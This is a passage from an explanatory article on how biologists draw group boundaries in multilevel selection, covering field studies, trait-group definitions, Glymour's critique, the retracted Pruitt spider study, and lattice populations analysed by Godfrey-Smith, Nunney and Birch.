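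That absence of group selection depended on which plants Donohue analysed. In a separate analysis, she considered only the plants in the middle of each group and averaged the traits of their neighbours. At high density, these central plants did better when their neighbours were short and heavy, the opposite of the pattern at intermediate density. Donohue suggests that neighbours affected central and edge plants in opposite ways, so the effects cancelled out across the group. Even a group that an experimenter has planted may therefore contain plants in quite different social situations.

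The low-density plants served as a check because Donohue did not expect them to interact. Neither group coefficient was significant, as she expected. But there were only 116 of these plants, and the standard errors were 2.25 for average height and 1.72 for average stem mass. These errors are about as large as the group coefficients at intermediate density, so the check could easily have missed an effect of that size.

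Laiolo and Obeso (2012), in *Multilevel Selection and Neighbourhood Effects from Individual to Metapopulation*, moved the group boundary much further. They studied Dupont's lark, a small songbird that lives in scattered patches of Spanish steppe. Males compete by copying one another's songs, and the trait was the number of distinct elements in a male's song. For each of 32 males with known life-spans, the group was the other singing males in his local population.

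Neither a male's own song complexity (coefficient 0.18) nor his neighbours' average (−0.14) significantly predicted his life-span in a regression with only linear terms. Laiolo and Obeso then added squared terms, so that life-span could peak or dip at intermediate values. The coefficient was 1.24 for the square of a male's own song complexity, so males with simple or very complex songs outlived average singers. It was −0.92 for the square of the neighbours' average, so males lived longest among neighbours with intermediate songs.

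When Laiolo and Obeso replaced the neighbours with the males of the nearest other population, up to 23 kilometres away, the coefficient for life-span was practically zero (−0.009). Across 19 populations, however, a population's growth rate rose with the complexity of its own songs (0.58) and fell with the complexity of the songs in the nearest population (−0.39). Laiolo and Obeso suggest that birds looking for a place to settle are attracted to complex song. But this analysis changed both the boundary and the measure of success, from a male's life-span to a population's growth, so its coefficients are not comparable with those for life-span.

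The life-span results are also uncertain. Laiolo and Obeso acknowledge that their small sample may have inflated them. They divided each male's life-span by the average for his group. If that group was his local population, the division would have removed any benefit that all its members shared equally, which is the kind of benefit a group coefficient should detect.

Philson, Martin and Blumstein (2025) used an algorithm to find the groups in a 19-year study of yellow-bellied marmots in Colorado (*Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild*). They linked two marmots if both used the same burrow or appeared at the same place within a day, and the algorithm assigned each animal to one group per year. This left out some important relationships because adult males often mate with females from several groups, so they added each adult male to every group in which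 he had interacted with at least one member. The groups then overlapped, but each male's own fitness counted only in his original group.

The final data covered 723 marmots in 172 groups. The traits described friendly contacts, such as how many companions an animal had and how easily its group would split in two. Selection strength averaged 0.76 (standard error 0.26) for individual traits and 1.03 (standard error 0.43) for group traits. The researchers conclude that selection on group structure was at least as strong as selection on individual behaviour. The standard errors are too large to show that it was stronger, and some of the group results were no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

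They did not report how the results would change under a different rule for drawing the groups. Their measure of individual traits may also matter, because they used each marmot's deviation from its group's average (z − Z) instead of its own trait value (z). Thies and Watson note that when the group trait is the average of the individual trait, this substitution makes contextual analysis equivalent to the Price approach, and the group coefficient becomes b₁ + b₂. The marmots' group traits were not simple averages, so the equivalence is not exact. Still, part of the reported selection on groups could reflect differences between individuals, which contextual analysis is supposed to separate out.

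### Whether a better fit identifies a group

Unlike the Price equation, a regression leaves residual error, so biologists can compare how well different groupings fit the data. This comparison seems to work in the ring, where the interacting pairs explain all the variance in offspring number, the fours 40%, and the shifted pairs 10%.

But three false pairings also fit perfectly. One is the pairing that gave the same Price terms as the true pairs, and it also gives the same coefficients. The other two are the pairings with the lowest between-group term, −0.5. For these, b₂ is −6, the group part is −0.75 and the individual part is +0.5. Despite its perfect fit, the regression then suggests that altruism benefits the individual and harms the group, which is the reverse of the truth.

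This is possible because the regression uses only traits, offspring numbers and group labels, not who helped whom. Only two of the 105 possible pairings are misleading, so a biologist who chose a pairing without looking at the offspring numbers would probably avoid them. A biologist who searched for the best fit would find those two tied with the true pairing. Testing the chosen groups on a new generation would help rule out a lucky fit, but it would not catch every false pairing.

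Neighbours also share an environment. If damp soil occurs in spots about half a metre wide, jewelweed plants on the same spot will tend to be large and fruitful. The size of a plant's neighbours would then predict its fitness even if the neighbours had no effect on it, and a neighbourhood circle about as wide as a damp spot might fit the data best. Donohue reduced this risk by repeating her analysis after removing differences between locations. Kelly's clipping experiment is better evidence because he changed the neighbours himself. The philosopher Bruce Glymour objects more generally to inferring interactions from regressions.

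Even Kelly's experiment doesn't show that 0.25 metres is the right boundary. He clipped everything within 30 centimetres and did not compare different distances, so he showed that nearby plants matter but not where their influence ends. Clipping plants at one distance at a time could measure how the influence declines, but it would not divide the stand into groups, because each plant has its own circle of neighbours, and two plants 20 centimetres apart share many but not all of them.

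## Trait groups: groups defined by effects on fitness

A biologist who watches the ring of eight can rule out the shifted pairs because all the help crosses their boundaries. David Sloan Wilson generalized this reasoning in his concept of trait groups, which end where a trait's effects on fitness end. This rule defines groups by what organisms do to one another instead of by where they are. But biologists have stated the rule in several ways, which do not always give the same groups.

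### Where the definitions differ

Wilson at first described trait groups in terms of space, defining them in 1975 as populations in areas smaller than that of the deme, the population that breeds together. Examples are the mosquito larvae in one water-filled container and the insects in one pat of dung. An animal that feeds faster leaves less food for the rest of its group, which lowers their fitness even if they never meet.

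His model shows why the boundary matters. Each group has N members, which are of type A or type B. Each A changes its own number of offspring by d and that of every other member of its group by r. If the whole population is one group, A increases when d is greater than r, which is the usual condition for individual selection. With many groups, one can rearrange Wilson's result as

d > r[1 − N(P − Q)]

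where P is the average proportion of A in the groups that A individuals belong to, and Q is the same average for B individuals. If all groups have the same mix, P equals Q and the condition is again d > r. If every group contains only one type, P − Q is 1, and A increases whenever an extra A raises its group's total output. Random grouping falls in between. Each A counts towards its own group's proportion, so P − Q is 1/N on average, and A increases if d is positive.

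An altruist has a negative d, so altruism can spread only if groups differ more than they would by chance. Wilson's example is an insect whose females arrive at random and lay several eggs each, and all the larvae in a place then mix. With ten eggs per female, A can spread even if d is almost as low as −9r. In the ring, d is −1, r is 3, N is 2, and P and Q are 0.75 and 0.25. These values make the right-hand side zero, so altruism declines, which matches the offspring counts.

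The derivation works only if each A affects all the other members of its group equally and nobody outside it. In a 1980 book, Wilson therefore shifted the emphasis from space to influence, describing a trait group as a set in which every individual affects every other.

In the same year, the population geneticists Marcy Uyenoyama and Marcus Feldman defined a group as the smallest set of individuals whose fitness does not depend on the make-up of any other group. In *Unto Others* (1998), Sober and Wilson defined a group as a set of individuals that influence one another's fitness with respect to a certain trait but not the fitness of outsiders. The set can last for any length of time.

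The word "smallest" gives a reason, which observation alone could not, to prefer the interacting pairs in the ring to the groups of four. Sober and Wilson's definition doesn't include that word, so whether the groups of four qualify depends on how strictly one reads "one another". They qualify if each member need only affect some other member, but not if every member must affect every other, because individual 1 helps individual 2 but has no effect on 3 or 4. The table applies the definitions to this case and three others.

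| Case | Uyenoyama and Feldman | Sober and Wilson, every member affects every other | Sober and Wilson, each member affects some other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of eight | Four pairs | Four pairs | Any combination of whole pairs |
| Row of five plants, each shading only the plants next to it | One group of five | No group | One group of five |
| Troop whose alarm calls a mute outsider overhears | Troop and outsider together | No group | No group |
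| Six deer that do not affect one another | Six groups of one | No group | No group |

The row of plants matters most, because many natural populations resemble it. A boundary anywhere in the row would separate two plants that shade each other. Uyenoyama and Feldman's definition therefore puts all five in one group, although the plants at the ends have no effect on each other. In a field of thousands, the same definition would put every plant in one group, so the between-group term would be zero. Wilson had allowed in 1975 for overlapping trait groups, with each plant at the centre of its own group, but his model covered only separate groups.

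Groups of one are also awkward, because they make all selection count as between-group, as in the ring. *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* (2026) avoids this by describing trait groups as associations of any duration between two or more individuals that affect fitness.

Uyenoyama and Feldman also define altruism differently from Sober and Wilson, as Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002) show in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*. Both definitions require altruists to do worse than selfish members of their own group. Sober and Wilson also require groups with more altruists to have a higher total output, whereas Uyenoyama and Feldman require individuals of both types to do better in such groups.

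These conditions can give different results even in groups of two. Suppose two cooperators leave three offspring each and two defectors leave one each, while in a mixed pair the defector leaves five and the cooperator none. Cooperators are then altruists under both definitions. If the defector in a mixed pair left seven offspring instead, cooperators would still be altruists under Uyenoyama and Feldman's definition but not under Sober and Wilson's, because a mixed pair would leave seven offspring in total and a pair of cooperators six.

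### Different groups for different traits

Because Sober and Wilson define a group with respect to a trait, the same animal can belong to different groups for different traits. For example, a population of birds might be divided into many flocks of eight. Within each flock, the birds groom each other in four fixed pairs, picking parasites from places a bird cannot reach by itself. Any bird that sees a hawk may also give an alarm call, which all eight hear. The trait groups are the pairs for grooming and the whole flock for calling.

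A biologist who used the grooming pairs to study calling would get a misleading estimate. Suppose four of the eight birds are callers. One grooming pair has two callers, two pairs have one caller and one silent bird, and one pair has two silent birds. Without calling, each bird would leave two offspring. Each caller reduces its own offspring by one and gives each of the other seven birds half an offspring more. Callers then leave 2.5 offspring and silent birds leave four, so the covariance of calling and offspring number within the flock is −0.375.

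All of this is selection within a trait group. A call benefits the caller's grooming partner no more than it benefits any other bird in the flock. But if the biologist divides the flock into grooming pairs, half of this selection (−0.1875) becomes a between-group term, and selection between pairs appears to oppose calling.

So one cannot ask whether a flock is a unit of group selection without naming a trait. That seems acceptable, since biologists already have to name a trait when they measure selection on individuals. Deciding what counts as one trait is harder. Suppose a single gene makes a bird both groom more and call more, with strong effects on its grooming partner and weak effects on the rest of the flock. Under Uyenoyama and Feldman's definition, the group is then the flock, even if most of the benefit stays within the grooming pairs. Treating grooming and calling as two traits would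 make the pair the group for grooming again, but a geneticist who follows the gene has only one frequency to explain. Wilson's model does not fit this case either, because it uses a single r for all the other members.

The offspring counts combine the effects of the two behaviours. A bird may leave many young because it has an attentive partner, because it lives among callers, or both. To estimate selection on grooming, the biologist has to remove the effect of calling, which requires knowing the groups for both behaviours.

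### Two friends trading favours

A definition that counts two individuals as a group, however briefly they interact, may seem too broad. In *The False Allure of Group Selection*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2012) argues that group selection makes less sense the more carefully one thinks about it. He objects, among other things, that any subset of people who interact becomes a group, even two friends who trade favours. Biologists usually explain such friendships by reciprocity, in which each friend gains more from the favours returned than they lose by giving.

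Kerr and Godfrey-Smith discuss Tit-for-Tat, a strategy in a standard model of reciprocity. A Tit-for-Tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. If each pair plays ten rounds with the payoffs from the first cooperation example above, two Tit-for-Tat players get 30 each and two constant defectors get 10 each. In a mixed pair, the Tit-for-Tat player gets nothing in the first round and one in each of the other nine, totaling 9, while the defector gets 14.

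A Tit-for-Tat player never does better than its partner. The strategy spreads only because pairs that use it do better than other pairs, and with random pairing it spreads once more than one player in 17 uses it. By Sober and Wilson's definition, Tit-for-Tat is therefore altruistic and favoured by group selection, as Pinker says.

Defenders of the trait-group definition see no fault in this consequence. Wilson and Sober's *Reintroducing group selection to the human behavioral sciences* (1994) presents reciprocity and kin selection as special cases of group selection, so that one theory covers processes that had seemed to compete. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, replying to Pinker, compares group-selection models with other accepted methods that split the total effect of selection into parts linked to different components of variance. On this view, calling the friends a group is no stranger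 than any other way of dividing the total effect.

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith argue that biologists should learn to switch between two descriptions. The first gives the number of offspring for each type of individual in each kind of group. In the ring, an altruist leaves four offspring with an altruistic partner and one with a selfish partner, while a selfish individual leaves five with an altruistic partner and two with a selfish one. The second gives each group's total output and how its members share it. Two altruists leave eight offspring, a mixed pair six and two selfish individuals four, and the altruist's share of a mixed pair's output is one sixth. Biologists can calculate either set of numbers from the other, so no observation could support one description over the other.

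This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the facts about friendship either rule out group selection or require it. It does not help identify the groups, because both descriptions start from the same list of pairs.

Pinker's objection also overstates how easily a set qualifies as a trait group. Two friends who also trade favours with other people affect outsiders, so they are not a group by Sober and Wilson's definition. Including those other people means including their friends too, and the set may grow to a whole town. The isolated pair in the model is a trait group, but for most real friendships the definition would give either a very large group or none.

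### Two alleles in one organism

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith, like Okasha in the gamete example, treat copies of a gene as individuals and the organism that carries two of them as a group. Such a group forms whenever an egg and a sperm fuse. The definition then applies to some familiar examples of natural selection.

One is heterozygote advantage, in which organisms with two different alleles, or versions of a gene, do better than organisms with two copies of either. The sickle-cell allele is the standard example. One copy protects against malaria, but two cause a serious disease. Suppose, for illustration, that organisms with two normal alleles pass on eight gene copies, those with one of each pass on ten, and those with two sickle-cell alleles pass on two. Organisms with one of each pass on five copies of each allele, so there is no selection within organisms, only between them. The sickle-cell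 allele increases when its frequency is below 20% and decreases when it is above.

If the organism is a group, this is pure group selection. The result does not depend on heterozygotes being special. Suppose deer with two copies of an allele for speed pass on four gene copies, those with one pass on three, and those with none pass on two. Mixed deer again pass on both alleles equally. A copy of either allele leaves half a copy more when paired with the allele for speed, because a faster deer passes on more of both its copies. The two copies affect each other's fitness, so they form a trait group. By this reasoning, almost all natural selection on animals with two copies of each gene is group selection.

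Wilson and Sober argue that selection operates on a nested hierarchy of units, in which an organism is a group in relation to its genes and an individual in relation to its herd. Thinking of the organism as a group is useful, for example, when some alleles get into more than their fair share of eggs or sperm, often at a cost to the organism's fertility. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith note that these systems have the same fitness patterns as the Prisoner's Dilemma and other two-player games.

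The answer is consistent, but it makes the term "group selection" uninformative unless one also gives the level. Evidence that organisms differ in fitness would not persuade someone who doubts that herds do. *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* reports the levels separately. It lists 280 studies that give empirical support for selection at more than one level. Of these, 90.4% concern groups of organisms, and the rest concern other levels, such as genes, cells and communities of several species. "Support" here means that researchers explicitly measured selection at different levels, so the total does not indicate how often selection between groups was stronger.

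### Glymour's argument that data cannot reveal trait groups

A biologist who accepts these consequences still has to identify the groups. In *Cross-Unit Causation and the Identity of Groups*, Glymour (2017) argues that most theories of group selection require groups to be real but define them in a way that makes this impossible to test.

He starts by requiring that members of a real group affect one another's fitness. These effects must be dense, meaning that they link most members to most others, so a crowd in which only two people interact is not a group.

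Each of n individuals could affect the n − 1 others, so there are n² − n possible effects, but there are only n observations, because each individual has one lifetime number of offspring. The ring has 56 possible effects and eight observations. With 100 individuals, there are 9,900 possible effects and 100 observations, so a larger sample makes the shortage of observations worse. No analysis can work out all the effects from the offspring counts without further assumptions.

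Researchers therefore test the simpler hypothesis that a group's average trait affects its members' fitness. Contextual analysis does this with a single coefficient, b₂. But the test can still come out positive after a researcher adds bystanders to the group, even though they affect no one.

In the ring, for example, suppose that each of the four interacting pairs has a selfish individual standing nearby, which neither gives nor receives help and leaves two offspring. A biologist who mistook the four trios for groups would find that b₁ is −1 and b₂ is 3. Including the bystanders halves b₂ from its value of 6 for the true pairs, but it is still positive, and in a large population with the same proportions it would be statistically significant. The biologist would conclude that selection acted on groups of three, even though one member of each trio does not interact with the other two.

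Glymour distinguishes two readings of how the test relates to being a group, and they have different consequences. On the identity reading, a set of organisms is a group because its average trait affects its members' fitness. The trio and the pair inside it are then both groups, and larger sets may be too. The test is good, but it no longer picks out one correct set of groups, which leads towards nominalism.

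On the evidential reading, a group consists of individuals with dense effects on one another, and the test only provides evidence of those effects. The trio passes the test but is not a group, so a positive result does not show that a biologist has found one, though groups may still exist.

Glymour argues convincingly that a positive b₂ does not prove the boundaries are right. The test still provides some evidence, because it rejects some wrong groups, such as the shifted pairs, for which b₂ was zero. The counting step is also correct, but it matters less if a biologist does not need to know every effect separately.

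### Randomising who is exposed to whom

Experiments can provide information that offspring counts alone do not. Statisticians call it "interference" when treating one individual affects the outcome for another. Interference is a nuisance in most experiments, but here the biologist wants to measure it. To do so, the researcher randomly assigns which individuals live together, or which of them have the trait, and then compares individuals that had different companions.

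If a researcher assigned partners in the ring at random many times, individuals with altruistic partners would average three more offspring than those with selfish partners. This is one average effect rather than 56 separate ones, so a reasonable number of observations is enough to estimate it. Random assignment also prevents confounding by shared surroundings such as damp soil, because a plant's soil cannot influence which of its neighbours the researcher picks at random.

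The same approach can detect the bystanders if the researcher varies each member of the trio separately. Changing a partner from selfish to altruistic adds three offspring, while changing the bystander adds none. A researcher who varies only the trio's average trait can repeat the mistake that Glymour finds in the regression, even with perfect randomisation. Trios with more altruists would still do better on average, because the extra altruist would sometimes be a partner.

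For plants without obvious partners, a researcher could clip a random half of the plants in a jewelweed stand and compare plants by how many clipped neighbours they have in each of several distance ranges. With 100 plants and three ranges, the researcher would estimate three average effects instead of 9,900 individual ones, but would have to choose the ranges beforehand. Many designs for experiments with interference make the stronger assumption that no effects cross the boundaries between known groups, so they can't be used to find those boundaries.

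Positive and negative effects on fitness can also cancel out in an average, as Donohue suspected they did in her densely planted sea rocket. An average effect of zero therefore does not prove that individuals have no effect on each other, and a positive average does not prove that every member affects every other. If a real group is one in which most members affect most of the others, randomising exposure can support the claim that a set of individuals is a real group, but it cannot test each member's effect on each of the others.

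Assigning partners at random lets a biologist measure the benefit of help, but it also removes any natural tendency of altruists to live together. Hamilton's rule requires an estimate of that tendency too, so the biologist has to measure it in an undisturbed population and then combine the two results.

### The spider colonies

A field study of the social spider *Anelosimus studiosus*, published by Jonathan Pruitt and Charles Goodnight in *Nature* in 2014, appeared to provide experimental evidence of this kind, but nobody should now rely on it. A committee at McMaster University, where Pruitt had worked, concluded that Pruitt fabricated the additional results in the paper and that the experiments behind them never took place, according to the university's *Research Integrity* report. The committee found that 14 months was too short for the work, that the reported timeline did not fit the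 spiders' annual life cycle, and that some of the methods were misleading and unreliable. Its finding of misconduct was against Pruitt, not Goodnight.

The case was part of a larger one, in which 15 of Pruitt's papers had been retracted by May 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *Spider researcher Jonathan Pruitt faked data in multiple papers, university finds* (2023). Pruitt typically claimed to have collected data in the field, then shared it with collaborators, who trusted that it was real.

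The dispute before the investigation is still instructive because the participants disagreed even though the colonies had fairly clear boundaries. Females of this species are either aggressive or docile. According to Gardner (2015), in *Group selection versus group adaptation*, the study found that larger colonies had more aggressive females where resources were rich and fewer where they were poor. Pruitt and Goodnight also reported that changing the ratio of the two types affected a colony's reproductive success, and concluded that the ratio was an adaptation of the colony. Gardner replied that this conclusion was unfounded and came from a conceptual misunderstanding.

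Grinsted, Bilde and Gilbert raised a more basic objection in *No conclusive evidence of group selection in spiders*, arguing that the data were unreliable and fitted individual selection equally well. In 2016, *Ecology and multilevel selection explain aggression in spider colonies* still treated the study as an interesting test case for comparing models with evidence.

A genuine experiment of this design could show that a colony's mix of spiders affects its success. But if it varied only the colony's overall ratio, it would have the same problem as the trios, because the difference in success could come from interactions among a few spiders in one part of the web, while the rest had no effect. To test this, a researcher would have to change the spiders in different parts of the web separately and see whose reproduction changed.

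## Populations with neighbours but no group boundaries

A biologist can measure how neighbours affect each plant in a stand of jewelweed, but the neighbourhoods overlap, so any boundary between groups would be arbitrary. In *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2006) argues that biologists should not describe selection in such a population as acting within and between groups, because the population has no groups.

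### What a partition requires

Every partition defines a relation between individuals, "is in the same group as". This relation is reflexive, because each individual is in the same group as itself. It is symmetric, because if Ann is in the same group as Bob, then Bob is in the same group as Ann. It is transitive, because if Ann is in the same group as Bob, and Bob is in the same group as Cat, then Ann is in the same group as Cat. Mathematicians call a relation with all three properties an equivalence relation.

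Any equivalence relation divides a population into separate groups. Each individual's group consists of that individual and everyone related to it. Two different groups cannot overlap, because a shared member would link everyone in one to everyone in the other, making them a single group.

For the groups to be more than a biologist's invention, some biological relation must determine which individuals belong together. Godfrey-Smith reasons that this relation must be an equivalence relation too. The obvious candidate is "has its fitness affected by the character of". Fitness here has to mean the number of offspring, because with relative fitness everyone would trivially affect everyone else through the population mean.

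In closed groups of five, where each member affects the other four and nobody else, the candidate relation is an equivalence relation. It is reflexive because an individual that switched from selfish to altruistic would change its own number of offspring. It is symmetric because any two members affect each other. It is transitive because if one individual affects a second and the second affects a third, all three are in the same group, so the first also affects the third.

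The same individuals could instead occupy a square lattice, where each interacts with those above, below, to the left and to the right. Each still has four partners, and the relation is still reflexive and symmetric. But it is not transitive, because an individual can affect its right-hand neighbour, and that neighbour the next one along, without the first affecting the third. The relation therefore does not partition the population into groups.

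Symmetry can also fail, as when a tall plant shades a short one but gets no shade from it. Godfrey-Smith discussed an asymmetric case in a 2008 follow-up.

### Altruism on a lattice

Godfrey-Smith simplifies the comparison by making both structures temporary. Individuals form groups or a lattice, reproduce asexually, and release their offspring into a common pool. The offspring then form new groups or a new lattice.

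In a small example, sixteen individuals occupy a four-by-four grid. The top row borders the bottom row and the left column borders the right, so each individual has exactly four neighbours. Each has two offspring by default. An altruist reduces its own number by one and raises each neighbour's by one.

| Row | Type | Altruistic neighbours of each individual | Offspring of each individual |
|---|---|---|---|
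| 1 | Altruist | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | Altruist | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Selfish | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | Selfish | 1 | 3 |

Altruists produce 32 of the 56 offspring, so their share rises from 50% to about 57%, and the covariance of altruism and offspring number is +0.25. Yet an altruist always leaves one fewer offspring than a selfish individual with the same number of altruistic neighbours. Both types do better with more altruistic neighbours. These are the conditions Godfrey-Smith uses to define altruism in a population without groups.

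Altruism spreads here because altruists have two more altruists as neighbours than selfish individuals do. Those extra neighbours give an altruist two more offspring, while helping reduces its own offspring by only one. If the two types alternated as on a chessboard, altruists would have no altruistic neighbours and selfish individuals would have four, and the altruists' share would fall to about 14%. If the sixteen individuals were placed at random, it would fall on average to about 41%.

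The important factor is correlated interaction, meaning that altruists meet altruists more often than selfish individuals do. Groups are one way to produce it, but Godfrey-Smith stresses that it can exist without them. He credits W. D. Hamilton with noticing this in 1975, in a paper that people usually read as endorsing multilevel selection. A year later, John Maynard Smith used populations without group boundaries to argue that kin selection is not always a form of group selection.

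In nature, correlation often arises because offspring settle near their parents, which Hamilton called population viscosity. This doesn't guarantee that altruism will spread. In *Master Class*, a published conversation with the philosopher Jonathan Birch, Wilson points out that a productive patch of altruists may fill up with its own offspring, whose competition for space can cancel the benefit of helping. Godfrey-Smith's common pool removes this complication, but it also removes the most obvious source of correlation, so the two altruistic rows have to be assumed.

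### Two attempts to find groups on the lattice

One possible fix is to put two individuals in the same group if a chain of interactions connects them. This relation is transitive, but on the lattice it connects everyone, so the whole population is one group and has no other group to compete with. Uyenoyama and Feldman's definition likewise put the whole row of shading plants in one group.

The other repair gives each individual its own cross-shaped group, consisting of itself and its four neighbours, so there are as many groups as individuals. Each individual belongs to five groups, once at the centre and four times at the edge, so its offspring count towards the output of all five.

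Most of the influences on a cross also come from outside it. Each of its five members has four neighbours, which makes 20 influences, and 12 of them come from outside. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of a selfish individual surrounded by four altruists. The cross alone does not determine how much the altruists contribute to the group's output, because three of each altruist's four neighbours lie outside it. With the offspring numbers above, the four altruists could leave between 4 and 16 offspring in total, depending on those outsiders.

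Godfrey-Smith knew of nobody who had calculated between-group and within-group differences for a population like this, though he allowed that a formal description might be possible. These differences can be calculated for the sixteen individuals. Counting individuals more than once normally distorts the averages in the Price equation, but here each individual counts exactly five times, so the averages are still correct. A cross centred on an altruist contains four altruists and averages 3.8 offspring per member, while one centred on a selfish individual contains one altruist and averages 3.2. The next table compares the result with three other ways of grouping the same individuals.

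| Grouping | Between-group term | Within-group term |
|---|---|---|
| One group, linked by chains | 0 | +0.25 |
| Sixteen overlapping crosses | +0.09 | +0.16 |
| Two-by-two blocks, from rows 1–2 and rows 3–4 | +0.25 | 0 |
| The same blocks moved down one row | 0 | +0.25 |

When each cross is treated as a group, the within-group term is positive because altruists leave four offspring in every cross and selfish individuals leave three. The usual definitions require altruists to do worse than selfish members of the same group, so nobody in this population would qualify as an altruist. Yet each helper would leave one more offspring if it stopped helping. Comparing members of the same cross is misleading because they do not share the same neighbours.

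An ordinary partition does no better, because moving the blocks down by one row shifts all the selection from between groups to within them. In the ring of eight, a biologist could reject the shifted pairs by watching who helped whom. On the lattice, the same observation cannot show which blocks are right, because every individual has two of its four neighbours inside its block and two outside, wherever the blocks begin.

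Godfrey-Smith concludes that multilevel selection requires non-arbitrary equivalence classes of individuals, "or at least an approximation to this situation". He does not claim that this is sufficient. When a population does not meet this requirement, he treats its structure as part of each individual's environment.

Few real groups are perfectly closed, and Godfrey-Smith accepts groups that overlap somewhat, provided they have reasonably clear boundaries and their members strongly affect one another. A biologist then has to resolve the overlap before using the Price equation. The marmot researchers did something similar for their regression when they added males to several groups but counted each male's own fitness in only one. Godfrey-Smith gives no measure of how much overlap is too much, and many natural populations fall between his closed groups and his lattice.

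### The case for treating neighbourhoods as groups

In the conversation with Birch, David Sloan Wilson defends his overlapping, or "continuous", trait groups partly on historical grounds. He says that theorists favoured discrete groups because they made the mathematics tractable, and that naturalists never thought groups needed sharp edges. He adds that even Wynne-Edwards described some populations without them.

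Wilson's main argument is that group-selection theory was meant to explain how a behaviour could spread despite putting the individuals who show it at a disadvantage to those around them. He thinks this problem is the same whether or not the groups have boundaries, so a definition of groups should cover both cases.

The lattice only partly supports his claim. Every altruist has one fewer offspring because it helps, but an altruist in row 2 still leaves more offspring than its selfish neighbour in row 3. Altruists do worse only when compared with selfish individuals that have similar neighbours. Wilson and the biologist E. O. Wilson summed up their theory in 2007 with the slogan that selfishness beats altruism within groups while altruistic groups beat selfish ones. The first half of that slogan is false when the groups are the overlapping crosses.

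Leonard Nunney's 1985 analysis handles the same population better because it doesn't need a partition. Each individual has one set of neighbours and therefore one neighbour average, however much the sets overlap. The neighbour regression comes from this method. Nunney was unusual at the time in taking populations without group boundaries seriously.

On the lattice, an individual's offspring number is 2 − z + 4N, where z is its own trait and N is the proportion of altruists among its neighbours. The individual part of the covariance is −0.25, and the neighbour part is 4 × Cov(N, z) = 4 × 0.125 = +0.5. These values match what happens, since helping lowers the helper's own offspring number and the association among altruists more than makes up for the loss. As with the uniform zebra herds, a biologist would need a less regular arrangement to estimate the coefficients from data.

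If individuals' types were unrelated to their neighbours' types, the neighbour part would be zero. On Nunney's account, costly helping therefore needs group selection to spread, whether or not the population has group boundaries. Godfrey-Smith calls the analysis valuable but thinks it assumes that individual selection could never explain altruism. He argues that an account centred on individuals can explain altruism if it includes who their neighbours are.

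Contextual analysis, which includes the individual in the average, also works for overlapping neighbourhoods. Godfrey-Smith interprets Samir Okasha as saying that it detects a kind of group selection there. For these neighbourhoods, the group part is b₂Cov(Z, z). In a partition, biologists can use b₂Var(Z) instead, because the covariance of Z and z equals the variance of Z. For the crosses, the covariance is 0.15 and the variance is 0.09. With b₁ = −2 and b₂ = 5, the correct formula gives the true total of +0.25, while the shortcut gives −0.05 and would lead a biologist to conclude that altruism was declining.

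The neighbourhood average is a legitimate variable, and leaving it out would hide why altruism spreads. It is less clear that its effect should be called "group selection". Soil moisture also affects how many offspring a plant has, and a regression can include it without treating damp patches as competing units. Nunney's method shows how much altruists gain from their neighbours, but it doesn't identify groups that out-reproduced others, and nobody could identify such groups on a lattice. Godfrey-Smith's description therefore seems better, although he and Nunney would agree on every number.

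### Birch's proposal that group structure comes in degrees

Jonathan Birch thinks the choice between saying such populations have groups and saying they don't is too stark. In *Kin Selection, Group Selection, and the Varieties of Population Structure*, Birch (2017) treats the difference between kin and group selection as a matter of degree in how a population is organised. He describes each population by two numbers, K and G, and calls the space of possible combinations "K-G space".

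G represents how clearly a population divides into real social groups. It is 1 when groups are fully discrete and stay isolated from each other for long periods, and 0 when the population has no structure. Birch's *Are kin and group selection rivals or friends?* (2019), excerpted in New Savanna's *Once more, kin selection and group selection* (2019), suggests borrowing measures from the study of networks, such as the clustering coefficient and relative density. A biologist would choose an appropriate measure, apply it to the network of social contacts, and average the results over one generation.

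The clustering coefficient is the proportion of pairs of an individual's contacts who are in contact with each other. It roughly measures transitivity, which the lattice lacked. The coefficient is 1 in closed groups of five and 0 on the lattice, because no two neighbours of the same individual on the lattice are neighbours of each other.

The clustering coefficient can't serve as Birch's G by itself, though. If each individual on a large lattice also interacts with its four diagonal neighbours, 12 of the 28 possible pairs among its eight neighbours interact, and the coefficient rises to 0.43, although the lattice still has no group boundaries. In a population where everyone interacts with everyone, the coefficient is 1, but G should be 0.

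Relative density deals with this by comparing contacts inside a proposed group with contacts that cross its edge, but someone has to propose the group first. In the two-by-two blocks, half of each individual's contacts stay inside the block, and that fraction is the same after the blocks are moved down one row. A measure of this kind can indicate that the blocks are poor groups, but not which of the two sets of blocks a biologist should use to calculate a between-group term.

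Field biologists can collect the data that Birch's proposal needs. Philson and colleagues measured clustering in their marmots and found that adult females were more likely to survive hibernation in less clustered groups. But they treated clustering as a trait of groups that their algorithm had already found, whereas Birch would use it to judge the extent to which a population has groups at all.

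Intermediate values of G are ambiguous because they are averages over time. A population that lives in closed groups for half of each generation and mixes freely for the other half could have a G of 0.5, but so could one that always lives in loose groups with many outside contacts. A biologist could define exact groups in the first population for any behaviour confined to the closed period, whereas any boundary drawn in the second would cut through some interactions. Biologists would want to know which kind of population a between-group term came from before trusting it.

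The other axis, K, represents how much of the genetic similarity between interacting individuals is explained by kinship. Relatives tend to resemble each other across the whole genome, but individuals can also share a single gene for other reasons, such as carriers recognising and seeking out one another. Birch therefore compares the correlation at the gene under study with the average correlation across the genome. K is 1 if all the correlation extends to the whole genome and 0 if all of it is specific to that gene.

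Birch applies the term "kin selection" to populations with high K and low G, such as plants in a continuous stand whose seeds fall nearby, and "group selection" to those with high G and low K. When both are high, as in the groups of related cells that gave rise to multicellular organisms, he uses "kin-group selection" and sees no point in debating which process is at work. When both are low, neither name fits well.

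This gives biologists something to investigate when they disagree. Birch describes E. O. Wilson as having moved across K-G space, from thinking that early human evolution involved mostly kin selection to thinking that it involved mostly group selection. Evidence about how people lived could bear on which view is right. Birch tells Wilson that modern people do not live in well-bounded, persisting groups, and that people in the Pleistocene may not have either. In the abstract of his talk *Kin Selection, Group Selection and the Deep Structure of Human Cooperation* (2016), Birch makes a parallel distinction for culture, between competition among stable, well-defined tribes and processes in looser social networks.

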